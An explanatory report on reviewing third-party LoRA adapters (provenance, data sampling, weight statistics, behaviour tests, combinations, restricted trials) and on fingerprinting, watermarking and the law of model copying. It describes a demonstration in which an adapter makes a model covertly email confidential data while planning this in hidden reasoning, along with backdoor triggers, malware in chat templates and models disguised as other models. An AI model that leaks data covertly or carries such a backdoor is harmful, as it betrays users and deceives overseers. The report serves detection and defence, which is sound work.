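The security researchers originsec published a demonstration of what an unreviewed adapter can do, and the software company Red Hat reproduced it in September 2026. The adapter was a 35-megabyte file for a Qwen model with half a billion weights. Training it took 270 examples and about six and a half minutes on a consumer graphics card.

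With the adapter loaded, the model worked as an assistant for researchers at a drug company. When a researcher asked for help with a document containing confidential drug data, the model emailed the data to an outside address and then wrote a normal reply that didn't mention the email. It planned the email in a reasoning block the researcher couldn't see. All the data was invented, and the email tool only wrote to a local file, so nothing left the computer.

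Red Hat tried four prompts with and without the adapter. The base model handled all four properly. With the adapter, the model still answered a public question and emailed a colleague correctly, but it leaked the data from both confidential prompts. The test shows that a reviewer can't infer safety from good performance on ordinary tasks, though four prompts are too few to show how reliably the adapter would leak data in practice.

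### Maker and history

The reviewer first identifies the adapter's maker and contacts them through an address found somewhere other than the download page. The maker's earlier adapters are also worth checking, especially for how the maker dealt with any faults.

An adapter's history matters because its files can change after people have started to trust them. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face that found five malicious models, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. In the main campaign, the attacker published files with hidden malware and activated it only in a later update. These were full models, but an adapter's maker can replace a file in the same way, so the hospital has to review each new version.

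A maker's good record shows that they have a reputation to lose and will probably answer questions, but it is weaker evidence about the file. A thief may have taken over the maker's account, or an honest maker may have used poisoned data (training data that somebody has altered to plant a behaviour). In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security post, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned saved models can both lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands.

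### Training data and other models' answers

The reviewer then asks for the training data, or for a random sample of the reviewer's choosing. The examples should suit the adapter's stated job and contain no private details. Typical signs that another model wrote the answers are a commercial model's name, a provider's standard refusal wording, or hundreds of answers with nearly the same opening. None of these is proof, and careful editing removes them, so the reviewer should also ask the maker which models contributed and whether their terms allowed it.

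A random sample is likely to include common problems but may miss rare ones. If 1 per cent of 12,000 examples contain a patient's name, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If somebody has planted 25 bad examples, the chance of including at least one of them falls to 47 per cent, and the reviewer still has to recognise it as bad.

Lelle (2026) planted reliable backdoors with about 25 poisoned examples, roughly 4 per cent of a small training set, in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights needed only about 15, fewer than one with 1.5 billion. Lelle used a single dataset, so it is unclear how many poisoned examples would be needed in a training set of 12,000.

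Sometimes an adapter's maker doesn't describe the training data, or lies about it. Qiu, Fang and colleagues found a way to work out what an image adapter was mainly trained to draw (*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, 2026). Their program first searches, without drawing any pictures, for prompts that match the inputs to which the adapter's weights respond most strongly. It then draws pictures for the best few prompts, with and without the adapter, and picks a prompt for which the adapter's pictures are consistent with each other and unlike the base model's.

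The researchers measured the distance between these pictures and pictures of the true subject, where 0 means a perfect match. The average was 0.114, compared with 0.383 for the best rival method that also started without knowing the subject. In a separate test, they used the method to check each adapter for its true subject and for a different one, and it was right 98.0 per cent of the time. The published scores are consistent with a test of 51 adapters in which the method missed one subject and wrongly accepted one.

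This method would help a sharing site find adapters that imitate real people without disclosure. But it looks for one dominant subject, so it may not find a rare hidden behaviour in a text adapter.

### Training recipe

The maker should state the base model, the rank, the adapted matrices, the training method and the number of passes through the data. A reviewer can confirm the rank and the matrices from the shapes of A and B in the file, but usually has to take the maker's word for the rest.

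An adapter's weights may contain some evidence of how it was trained. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for one Llama model with 3 billion weights. Ten were "healthy" adapters that had learned to imitate good answers. Fourteen came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Paul reversed the preferences, so eight of these adapters favoured harmful answers and six favoured unhelpful ones. Ten more came from steering, in which Paul calculated a change from the model's internal activity and wrote it into the adapter. The other four came from an earlier experiment.

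Paul scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random bad adapter above a random good one. A perfect classifier scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and always ranking them the wrong way round scores 0. A classifier trained on healthy and DPO adapters scored 1.00 on others of the same kinds. It scored 0.00 on the steering adapters because it rated every one healthier than every DPO adapter. The steering adapters also made the model produce gibberish, so a working adapter made by that method might give a different result.

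The classifier may also have achieved its perfect score by detecting the training method instead of the harm, because all the healthy adapters had learned by imitation and none by DPO. A fair test would include adapters trained by DPO with the preferences the right way round. Paul's comparison of the two DPO groups avoids this problem and also scored 1.00, but on only five test adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, a random score would separate them perfectly one time in ten.

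If the maker will share the full dataset, the hospital can train the adapter itself. Three passes over 12,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, on a model with 7.6 billion weights, would take a little over two hours on a rented H100 and cost about $8. The hospital would then know which data and settings produced its file, which it can't establish by inspecting the maker's file. Any poisoned examples in the dataset would still affect the new adapter.

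### Inspecting the file

An adapter's weights file should contain only numbers, in a format that can't run code. The reviewer can check the file's size against the number of weights. A rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B has about 40 million weights, so at 16 bits each the file should be about 81 megabytes. If it is much larger, the reviewer should find out why. The reviewer should also look for scripts and for a chat template, the text pattern that software wraps around each prompt. The attacker in Düzgün's main case used a chat template to make the model print the command that unpacked the malware.

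Red Hat's adapter would pass all of these checks because the leak is in its weights. The adapter has 8.8 million weights, which at 4 bytes each come to 35 megabytes, so the file contains nothing extra.

Lelle tested whether simple statistics on the weights could reveal a backdoor. The adapters were for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, and their job was to label prompts as attacks or harmless. Four were clean, and 30 came from training data with poisoned examples that taught the model to label any attack harmless if it began with a particular phrase. For each of the 196 corrected matrices, Lelle calculated the typical size of the numbers in the correction:

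size = ‖BA‖ / √(d_in × d_out)

‖BA‖ is the Frobenius norm of BA, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The adapter's score is the standard deviation of these norms across the matrices, so it is high when training has changed some matrices much more than others. The calculation takes under a second and doesn't involve running the model.

| Base model and rank | Clean adapters, score × 10,000 | Poisoned adapters, score × 10,000 | AUC |
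|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 0.775–0.813 (3 adapters) | 0.829–0.855 (3) | 1.000 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 1.024–1.052 (4) | 1.062–1.119 (30) | 1.000 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 1.255–1.281 (3) | 1.304–1.343 (3) | 1.000 |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 0.578–0.632 (4) | 0.573–0.642 (19) | 0.645 |

The score perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters at each rank on the smaller model. On the larger model, it was not much better than guessing, and none of the other 18 statistics Lelle tried scored above 0.70.

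### Why a perfect score may not carry over

The perfect result at rank 16 was very unlikely to be luck, since a meaningless score would put all four clean adapters below all 30 poisoned ones only about once in 46,000 tries. But the adapters were nearly identical in every other way, with the same job, dataset and length of training. The lowest poisoned score was only 1 per cent above the highest clean one, and a difference that small is visible only when nothing else varies.

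Adapters on a sharing site vary in all these ways. Changing the rank from 8 to 32 raised the clean scores by about 60 per cent, so a threshold set at rank 16 would miss every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flag every clean one at rank 32. A reviewer can read the rank from the file and choose a threshold for that rank. No similar fix exists for the 7-billion-weight model, where the random numbers at the start of training affected the score more than the poisoning did.

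The number of clean adapters also matters. Lelle set the threshold at the highest of the four clean scores, so none of the four could exceed it. A fifth clean adapter made in the same way would have a one in five chance of scoring above the threshold and causing a false alarm.

The score may reflect unusual training examples in general rather than backdoors. One adapter trained with five poisoned examples had no working backdoor, yet it scored 1.101, well above the threshold of 1.052. If so, an adapter trained on varied, unpoisoned data could also exceed the threshold.

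A larger study deals with one of these problems. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) tested 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, and reports 97 per cent accuracy and a false-positive rate below 2 per cent. This is better evidence, but it still covers only one base model. Even a 2 per cent rate would be awkward for a sharing site, because if ten of 10,000 uploads had backdoors, the site would flag about 200 clean adapters to catch at most ten bad ones.

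A reviewer should therefore treat a weight score only as a reason to examine an adapter more closely, and only if the score can be compared with those of clean adapters of the same rank for the same base model. A reviewer can learn very little from a low score on an unfamiliar model.

### Behaviour with and without the adapter

The reviewer next runs the same prompts with and without the adapter. Red Hat recommends including prompts that should not trigger any tool, material that looks confidential, and made-up secrets that would reveal a leak if they appeared elsewhere. The reviewer should also test refusals, which ordinary fine-tuning can weaken. The test has to record every action the model attempts, because someone who read only the replies in Red Hat's demonstration would have approved the adapter.

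Testing an adapter's accuracy on its normal task does not reveal hidden behaviour. One of Lelle's clean adapters and one with a fully working backdoor both labelled 95.7 per cent of ordinary test prompts correctly, but the backdoored adapter also labelled every attack that began with the trigger phrase as harmless.

Lelle's behaviour test checks for such phrases by putting each of 21 phrases in front of known attacks and measuring how often the adapter then classifies the attack as harmless. The suspicion score is the highest rate for any phrase minus the average rate, and anything above 0.025 counted as suspicious. One adapter with a working backdoor scored 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70, while a clean adapter scored 0.02.

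This test caught all 30 poisoned adapters, even without the exact trigger, as long as the list included similar phrases. With no similar phrases, it caught 25. Lelle then tried a longer trigger made of common words. With that trigger and no similar phrases, the test failed completely, giving three poisoned adapters scores of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031 and a clean one 0.029.

The threshold worked without adjustment on small groups of adapters for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model and a Llama model, so Lelle considers behaviour tests more portable than weight scores. That is probably right, but the threshold must still be used carefully. In the experiment with the longer trigger, the clean adapter scored 0.031 on a fuller list of phrases, so the 0.025 threshold would have wrongly flagged it.

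CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. On Lelle's smaller model, the second check, a weight score, caught all five poisoned adapters that the behaviour test had missed, but on the larger model it caught no additional ones.

If 300 varied prompts produce no bad behaviour, the reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 similar prompts would. The test can't rule out a trigger that ordinary prompts never contain, and its result may not apply to another computer. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) shows a language model that behaved normally on an NVIDIA GPU but executed a command when the same weights ran on an Apple computer, because the two machines round numbers slightly differently. The hospital should run its tests on the type of machine it will use for real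 work.

### Adapters in combination

Two adapters can each pass every test and still cause harm together. When a server loads both, their corrections add up:

W' = W + γ₁B₁A₁ + γ₂B₂A₂

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request whenever an internal score is above zero, and the base model's score for that request is 1.0. Two adapters each lower the score by 0.6. Either one alone leaves it at 0.4, so the model still refuses, but together they bring it to −0.2 and the model complies. In real models the effects don't add up this exactly, because the layers after the correction can strengthen or weaken its effect.

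An attacker could split a harmful change between two adapters, but the same split can also happen by accident if two honest makers each weaken the model's refusals a little through ordinary training. The reviewer of either adapter would see a small change and reasonably accept it.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten adapters form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs, and each adapter can also run at different strengths. The hospital can instead list the few combinations it needs, test those, and set its loading software to block the rest.

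The same problem affects anyone who downloads a merged adapter. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* cites research in which backdoors spread as people reused adapters. The reviewer therefore needs to know every adapter that went into a merged file, because whoever merged them may not have checked them.

### A restricted trial

An adapter that has passed the checks so far can start real work, with limits. The model should have no tools or outside connections that the job doesn't need, and a person should check its output. The hospital should also keep a log that the model can't change.

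Red Hat advises loading approved adapters when the server starts and blocking the addition of others later. vLLM, the program it used to run the model, can accept new adapters over the network while running, though this is off by default. Anyone who could reach a server with that setting on could load an adapter, use it and remove it without changing a file on disk. Red Hat's sample network rule limits who can send requests to the model. To stop a leak like the one in the demonstration, the hospital would also need to limit where its tools can send messages.

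A trial can include a check on each incoming prompt. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *LoRAScan* that prompts with a trigger tend to cause a spike in Ax, the short list of numbers that an adapter calculates before multiplying by B. Their program first runs 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5 per cent of adapted matrices where Ax varies least. It then rejects any prompt that causes an unusually large spike at those matrices. Setup takes about 12 seconds, and each check about 30 milliseconds.

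Tests of LoRAScan used 75 backdoored adapters covering five base models, five kinds of backdoor and three harmful behaviours. It rejected 98.49 per cent of 12,475 prompts with triggers and wrongly rejected 3.41 per cent of the same number without them. If scores for ordinary prompts followed a normal distribution, the threshold should have produced only about 0.1 per cent false alarms. At the measured rate, a hospital that summarises 1,000 notes a day would have to handle about 34 rejected notes by hand. LoRAScan also needs access to the adapter's internal numbers, so a customer who uses the model through someone else's service can't run it. An attacker who knew the method might train an adapter to avoid the spikes.

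A quiet trial shows that the adapter worked safely on the notes it received. But the trial can miss a backdoor triggered by a later date or a rare subject, so the hospital should keep the cheaper limits after the trial ends.

### A worked review

The imaginary clinic's adapter for summarising patient notes has a valid signature and a full manifest, and the hospital wants to use it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All the findings below are invented.

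| Step | Finding | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Maker and history | The clinic confirms by phone that it made the adapter. It has published two others and promptly fixed a fault in one. | Continue |
| Training data | In a sample of 300 summaries, 30 read like a commercial model's. The clinic admits that such a model drafted about 1,200 of the 12,000, and that its terms forbid this use. | Ask for a new version without them |
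| Training recipe | The rank and matrices match the manifest. The clinic can't share the full dataset because it contains patient records. | The hospital can't retrain the adapter itself |
| File inspection | The file is 81 megabytes and contains only numbers. The hospital has no clean adapters to compare it with. | Continue, without a weight score |
| Behaviour tests | Serious omissions fall from 24 in 300 summaries to 6. Refusals of dangerous requests fall from 96 in 100 to 85. | Use for summaries only |
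| Combination test | With the hospital's letter-writing adapter also loaded, serious omissions rise to 21 in 300. | Never load the two together |
| Restricted trial | The model summarises 4,000 notes without trying to use a tool or contact another machine. | Continue with the same limits |

The hospital will use the adapter only to summarise notes, on one base model, with no other adapter loaded, no tools and no outside connections. A clinician must check every summary. Staff can't type their own questions into the system, which makes the weaker refusals tolerable. The hospital won't share the file, and approval for the adapter lapses after three months unless the clinic sends a version trained without the commercial model's drafts. Removing the drafts and retraining should cost the clinic only a few dollars in machine time, though it may also need to write replacements. The hospital will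 have to review the new version but can reuse its test prompts.

The hospital would fully accept the adapter only with a better result on refusals and a clear right to use all the training data. It would have refused the adapter at once if nobody at the clinic had recognised it, or if the file had contained unexplained code. Given the same findings, it would also refuse this adapter for a system that could send emails. The adapter leaked nothing in 4,000 notes, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,300, and with email access a single leak could send a patient's records to a stranger before anyone checked.

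## Showing that a released model is a copy, and what can be done about it

Calling a released model a copy can mean that it behaves like another model, that it was trained on another model's answers, or that it contains someone else's weights or adapter. Each of these claims needs different evidence and has different innocent explanations.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
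|---|---|---|
| It behaves like the teacher | A low distinguishing advantage, compared with that of unrelated models | Similar training data, or ordinary skill at the same task |
| It trained on the teacher's answers | A hidden mark in the teacher's text that reappears in the student's | The developer had permission, or the answers were in public data |
| It contains someone's weights or adapter | Matching weights, or planned answers to secret questions | A licence allowed the reuse, or the accuser is the one who copied |

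An owner who can download the suspect file can test the last claim directly. An unaltered copy has the same hash as the original. A slightly altered copy has nearly the same numbers in A and B, which is very unlikely by chance because separately trained adapters start from different random numbers. But many suspect models run behind a service, where the owner can only send prompts and read the answers.

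### Secret questions with planned answers

An owner can prepare for this by planting a model fingerprint before release. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, describe a method with five steps:

1. Write ten secret questions. They can be strings of random tokens, or sensible questions that people would rarely ask.
2. List 256 short answers, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt".
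3. For each question, compute a hash of that question together with the full sets of questions and answers. The last part of the hash is a number from 0 to 255, which picks the answer.
4. Train the model to give those answers, and include ordinary examples so that the rest of its behaviour stays the same.
5. Put the questions to the suspect model, and claim ownership if at least two of its ten replies begin with the planned answer.

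The hash makes it hard for an owner to pick answers that the suspect would have given anyway. In tests on models without the fingerprint, the chance of a planned answer was below 1 in 1,000 per question. The false-positive rate is therefore about:

45 × 0.001² = 0.000045, or 1 in 22,000

The 45 is the number of ways to choose two questions from ten. This rate applies only if the owner fixed the questions before seeing the suspect model. Otherwise, a dishonest claimant could try sets of questions until two answers happened to match, and a computer could try 22,000 sets quickly. A court or sharing site should therefore ask for proof of when the questions were fixed, such as a hash of them in a public log.

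Russinovich and colleagues also planted fingerprints in three models' adapters, which they had trained on medical conversations. They needed at most two tries for a 99 per cent chance of getting two planned answers, and the adapters' loss on their normal task rose by less than 2 per cent.

The retraining tests used full models, so they are only a rough guide to how long an adapter's fingerprint would last. After three passes through a medical dataset, a Llama model with 8 billion weights needed up to 25 tries with random questions and at most two with sensible ones. On a version that had not been trained to follow instructions, sensible questions did worse, and one setting needed 270 tries. Compressing the weights to 8 bits made little difference. Rewording every answer left only two of the ten fingerprints working, just enough to support a claim.

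A fingerprint of this kind shows that a model contains the owner's weights. It doesn't detect distillation, because a copier who collects ordinary answers never asks the secret questions, so the student model never learns the planned replies.

### Marks that survive merging

An adapter's fingerprint also has to survive being combined with other adapters. In *LoRAGuard* (2025), Lv, Xiahou and colleagues trained a similar secret response while other adapters were attached to the model, so that it would still work when adapters were combined. They added a second response that appears if somebody subtracts the adapter, which people sometimes do to remove a behaviour from a model.

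With three other adapters attached, both responses worked almost every time on a small language model and on an image generator. With nine attached to the language model, one response still worked every time and the other worked 68 per cent of the time. By then the model's accuracy on its normal task had fallen to 59 per cent, so a thief would have gained little from the combination. The responses also stayed detectable after further training on 1,500 examples.

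The language model labelled text as positive or negative, and the planned responses were those same two words. An unrelated model could give the planned word about half the time on a balanced set of inputs, so a 68 per cent match is much weaker evidence than a 100 per cent match. Anyone using this test should first run it on several unrelated models to find out how often they match by chance. Lv and colleagues did not try to protect against copying through answers.

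An image adapter can mark every picture it generates. In *AuthenLoRA*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) trained adapters to draw in a certain style while hiding a 48-bit code in each image. The code can identify which user the owner gave the adapter to. A separate decoder typically reads 47 of the 48 bits correctly.

If the decoder guesses each bit of an unmarked image at random, at least 41 bits must be correct for a match to have a false-positive rate of one in a million. At that rate, the decoder recognised every marked image in the main test, and 96 per cent after changes such as blurring and compression. Detecting whether an image contains any code at all is harder. The decoder wrongly found a code in 1.15 per cent of unmarked images, so an owner should search for a particular code where possible.

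After the marked adapter was merged with five public style adapters, more than 90 per cent of the bits were still correct. The decoder still recognised every image when the adapter's rank was 64, but none when it was 32. One possible reason is that the code enters the adapter through a list of numbers whose length equals the rank, and 32 numbers may be too few to carry 48 bits.

### Watermarks in a teacher's text

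A mark can show that a student trained on a teacher's answers only if it is in the answers themselves. Some commercial services now add such a mark for legal reasons. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), EU law has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August, so new Claude models watermark their text worldwide. The watermark carries no information about the user, so it can't show which account collected an answer.

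A text watermark works through the random choices a model makes between suitable words. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe a version in which software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to calculate a number R, between 0 and 1, for every possible next token. If the model gives token v the probability p_v, the software picks the token with the highest value of:

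R_v^(1/p_v)

Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, and their R values are 0.5 and 0.7. The formula gives 0.31 for "grey" and 0.41 for "overcast", so the software picks "overcast". R changes with the preceding words, and over many sentences "grey" still appears 60 per cent of the time. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can recalculate R for each token in a text and add up:

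S = −Σ ln(1 − R)

In unmarked text, each token adds 1 on average. Marked text contains more tokens with a high R, so it scores higher. Here, "overcast" adds 1.2. The mark is weak where the model has little choice of token, and Anthropic notes that code usually carries less of it than other text.

Sander and colleagues found that a student model trained on watermarked answers picks up a faint version of the watermark. Detecting it without false accusations is difficult. One test feeds watermarked text to the suspect model and counts how often it predicts tokens that the watermark key favours. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that a model that was not trained on watermarked answers can still score above chance, because it resembles the model that wrote the text and predicts many of the same words.

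### Comparing the real key with decoys

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, deal with this by comparing the real key with 999 decoy keys that the teacher never used for its customers. The owner has the teacher answer a set of prompts under each key, and puts different prompts on the same subject to the suspect. For each set of answers, the owner calculates how the weights of a small separate model would move if it trained on them. After removing the movements that unrelated models also cause, the owner ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their movement matches the suspect's. The result is:

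p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / 1,000

If the suspect model's answers contain no trace of the real key, that key is as likely as any decoy to rank first, which happens once in 1,000 times. This rate is an average over all the keys the owner might have drawn. A particular key could, by chance, match several models that are not copies, so two accusations based on the same key are not fully independent.

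The researchers trained 1,200 students of 24 kinds on watermarked mathematics answers, and repeated this for watermarks that combine the key with one, two or three preceding tokens. The table gives the share of students they detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

| Preceding tokens used by the watermark | New test | Earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1% |

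Most of the students it missed had failed to learn the mathematics. Further tests used the three-token version, a single kind of student and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Condition | Share of students detected |
|---|---|
| Adapter of rank 16 | 16% |
| Adapter of rank 512 | 100% |
| At most 10% of the training answers marked | About 1%, the same as chance |
| 75% of the training answers marked | Over 90% |
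| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning afterwards | 93–100% |
| Further training on unmarked examples | 1–4% |
| The same, but with access to the student's weights | 95–100% |

Small adapters are therefore the hardest to detect. The insurance team's 5,000 replies would fit in a rank-1 adapter, and even at rank 16 the test missed five out of six student models. A large copy is easier to detect, but ordinary training afterwards can hide the mark from anyone who sees only the model's answers. The mark stays in the weights, but the test that found it also used the exact answers the student was trained on. A provider might have some of those answers if it had already linked the copier's accounts.

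The owner also has to test a suspected copy on the subject it was trained to imitate. When Chang and colleagues tested student models trained on mathematics, the detection rate fell to 4 per cent with programming prompts and 1 per cent with general chat prompts. A negative result in one subject is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't copy in another.

False alarms add up here as they do with flagged requests. If 10 of 1,000 models had trained on a provider's answers, the three-token test would catch four or five of them at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and wrongly flag about one other model. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it would catch six or seven but wrongly flag about ten others.

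Researchers are also looking for stronger marks. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) uses a proxy model to help design marks that affect students more. In tests on students with rank-128 adapters, it gave a better balance between the quality of the teacher's answers and the strength of the mark than an ordinary watermark. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) covers copiers who ask a teacher only to grade answers, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did. The teacher can adjust its scores slightly to leave a pattern in the form of the student's answers and in how the student solves problems. The pattern was still detectable after further training, but deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more.

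### When one model passes for another

Tests that identify a model by its behaviour can be fooled. *Your “Pro” LLM Subscription May Actually Be “Free”* (Zhang, Li and Wang, June 2026) showed that an adapter can make a weaker model pass for a stronger one. A dishonest service could use this to charge for an expensive model while running a cheap one. In the most successful case, the disguised model passed an identity test 95 per cent of the time, and the real one passed 92 per cent of the time. Other tests were harder to fool, and imitating a model from a different family sometimes failed completely.

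The adapter changed the model's manner far more than its ability. In the same case, the disguised model scored 38 per cent on a general-knowledge test, and the real one scored 59. A customer who doubts that a service is running the real model should therefore also ask difficult questions with known answers. An owner looking for copies should rely on evidence that depends on a secret key.

### Contracts, ownership and trade secrets

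An owner with good evidence of copying must still find a legal rule that the copier broke, and the most obvious place to look is the contract. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from using their services to train competing models. The provider can close the account of a customer who does so and sue for breach of contract. The provider may still have to show that the student competes with its own product, which is much easier against a rival laboratory than against an insurance team that uses the student to draft its own letters. The contract also binds only those who agreed to it, and a hospital that downloads an adapter from a sharing site usually has no agreement with the teacher's owner.

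American courts have disagreed about whether contracts can restrict the use of material that copyright doesn't protect. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that limited what a buyer could do with a database of telephone listings. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a trial judge dismissed X's contract claim over the copying of public posts because the claim would have given X control that copyright law withholds. A model provider would cite *ProCD*, while a copier would cite *X Corp.* and Henderson and Lemley, who doubt that terms limiting competition are enforceable.

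Copyright gives the provider little protection. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), an American appeals court held that a work needs a human author, so a text written entirely by a model has no copyright in the United States. How much a person must add to change this is unsettled. Providers' terms also tend to give customers whatever rights exist in the answers, so the provider has no copyright to enforce. A watermark doesn't help, since Anthropic says it has no bearing on who owns a text.

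Trade-secret law depends more on how the copier got the material. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act covers valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids getting that information by improper means, such as theft or misrepresentation, but allows reverse engineering. The law fits the case of somebody who steals an unreleased adapter from a company's server well, but not that of an ordinary customer who learns from answers the company chose to show.

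Large-scale copying through false accounts falls between these cases. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A provider could make a similar argument about the collection of millions of its model's answers. The argument would be stronger for hidden reasoning, which the provider takes care to protect, than for final answers.

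### Sanctions on foreign copiers

A judgment from an American court may have little effect on a company in China, so the US government's powers matter more in such cases. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, requires the president to sanction foreigners who take part in significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. To use it against distillation, officials would have to treat the collected answers as trade secrets, which raises the difficulties described above.

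Export controls avoid that question. The Commerce Department can put a company on its Entity List, which restricts the American goods and technology the company can receive. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025, citing China's military modernisation. The listing may have made chips harder for Zhipu to obtain, but Anthropic still accused the company of large-scale distillation in September 2026.

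Congress could write a law aimed specifically at distillation. Its definition of distillation would need to depend on conduct such as fraud or bypassing the protections on a model's reasoning, because a definition based only on training one model with another's answers would also cover routine, authorised work.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

EU rules determine who must document a modified model and answer for it. The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, among other things, to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The new provider's duties cover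 only the modification.

For training all of a model's weights, this means roughly a third as many tokens as the original training used. For Apertus, that would be about 5 trillion tokens, while the insurance team's final run used 12 million.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use a fixed threshold. It is a third of 10^23 operations for most general-purpose models, and a third of 10^25 for those the Act treats as posing systemic risk. The table compares the lower threshold, 3.3 × 10^22, with the training runs in the earlier budget.

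| Answers bought | Operations in one training run | Share of the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6,250 insurance replies | 2.2 × 10^18 | 0.006% |
| 250,000 worked answers | 2.7 × 10^20 | 0.8% |
| 16 million answers | 6.9 × 10^21 | 21% |

Even the industrial copier's run falls well short of meeting this test. Almost nobody who makes an adapter will become a provider under it, though a company that trained its own base model would already be that model's provider.

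The rule's weakness is that it relies on training computation, and an adapter that needs little computation can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites research that lists fine-tuning among the ways to reach advanced capabilities while staying below a training threshold. But a threshold low enough to cover a small, harmful adapter would also cover thousands of hobbyists and small clinics. Ansari reports one proposal to begin with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers before regulating those who modify their models. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, including some medical devices, don't depend on training computation, so they suit a hospital's adapter better.

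### How use restrictions fade

Developers of downloadable models often attach a licence that forbids harmful uses. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how long such restrictions stay visible as people adapt, merge and republish the models. The researchers examined 2.1 million models on Hugging Face and traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 restricted ones.

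The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps:

share after h steps ≈ 0.5^(h / 1.31)

The figure falls from 59 per cent after one step to 20 per cent after three and 2 per cent after seven. An adapter counts as one step from its base model, and merging it into a new model adds another. At seven steps, public records were complete enough to show whether a restriction applied for only 9 per cent of models. The restriction may still be legally binding, but a hospital that downloads such a model can't easily find out.

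Software packages on PyPI, a site for sharing Python code, kept more of their licence restrictions than models did. The average strictness of their licences fell by more than half in two steps, then roughly levelled off. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to software listing the packages it depends on in a machine-readable form, while a model's weights carry no record of its ancestors' licences. The explanation is plausible, although the comparison is inexact because one measurement counts visible restrictions and the other scores strictness.

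They also simulated remedies. Rules that automatically copied a licence from parent to child did almost nothing unless the site enforced them nearly everywhere, because many families of models had no clear licence to copy. Requiring every model to declare a licence worked better. With 75 per cent enforcement, records stayed usable for an average of about 20 steps. However, the simulation marked a model as restricted whenever its ancestors' terms were unknown, which would restrict some models against their makers' wishes. A signed manifest that names the base model and its permitted uses would preserve the actual terms.

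### The case for open reuse

Open reuse lets a clinic keep patient notes on its own machines and a small company switch suppliers without losing the way it works. If a few providers, having trained their own models on other people's writing, could forbid everyone to learn from those models' answers, they could keep out the competitors most likely to lower prices.

Wider use of AI makes a broad ban harder to apply fairly. Model-written text is now common on the web, so a developer who never opened an account with a provider may still train on its answers. In the watermark tests, detection was no better than chance when at most a tenth of the training answers carried the mark, so a positive result is more likely to reflect heavy use of a teacher's text than accidental exposure. It still can't show who collected the text or whether they had permission.

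The providers' strongest complaints concern fraud, stolen files and the loss of safeguards. A law can address each without making imitation unlawful. It can punish false accounts and theft regardless of what the copier builds, and hold whoever deploys a dangerous model responsible, whether or not the model is a copy. Under such a law, the insurance team would have to answer for any promise it broke to its provider, but nobody could claim to own the style of the team's letters.
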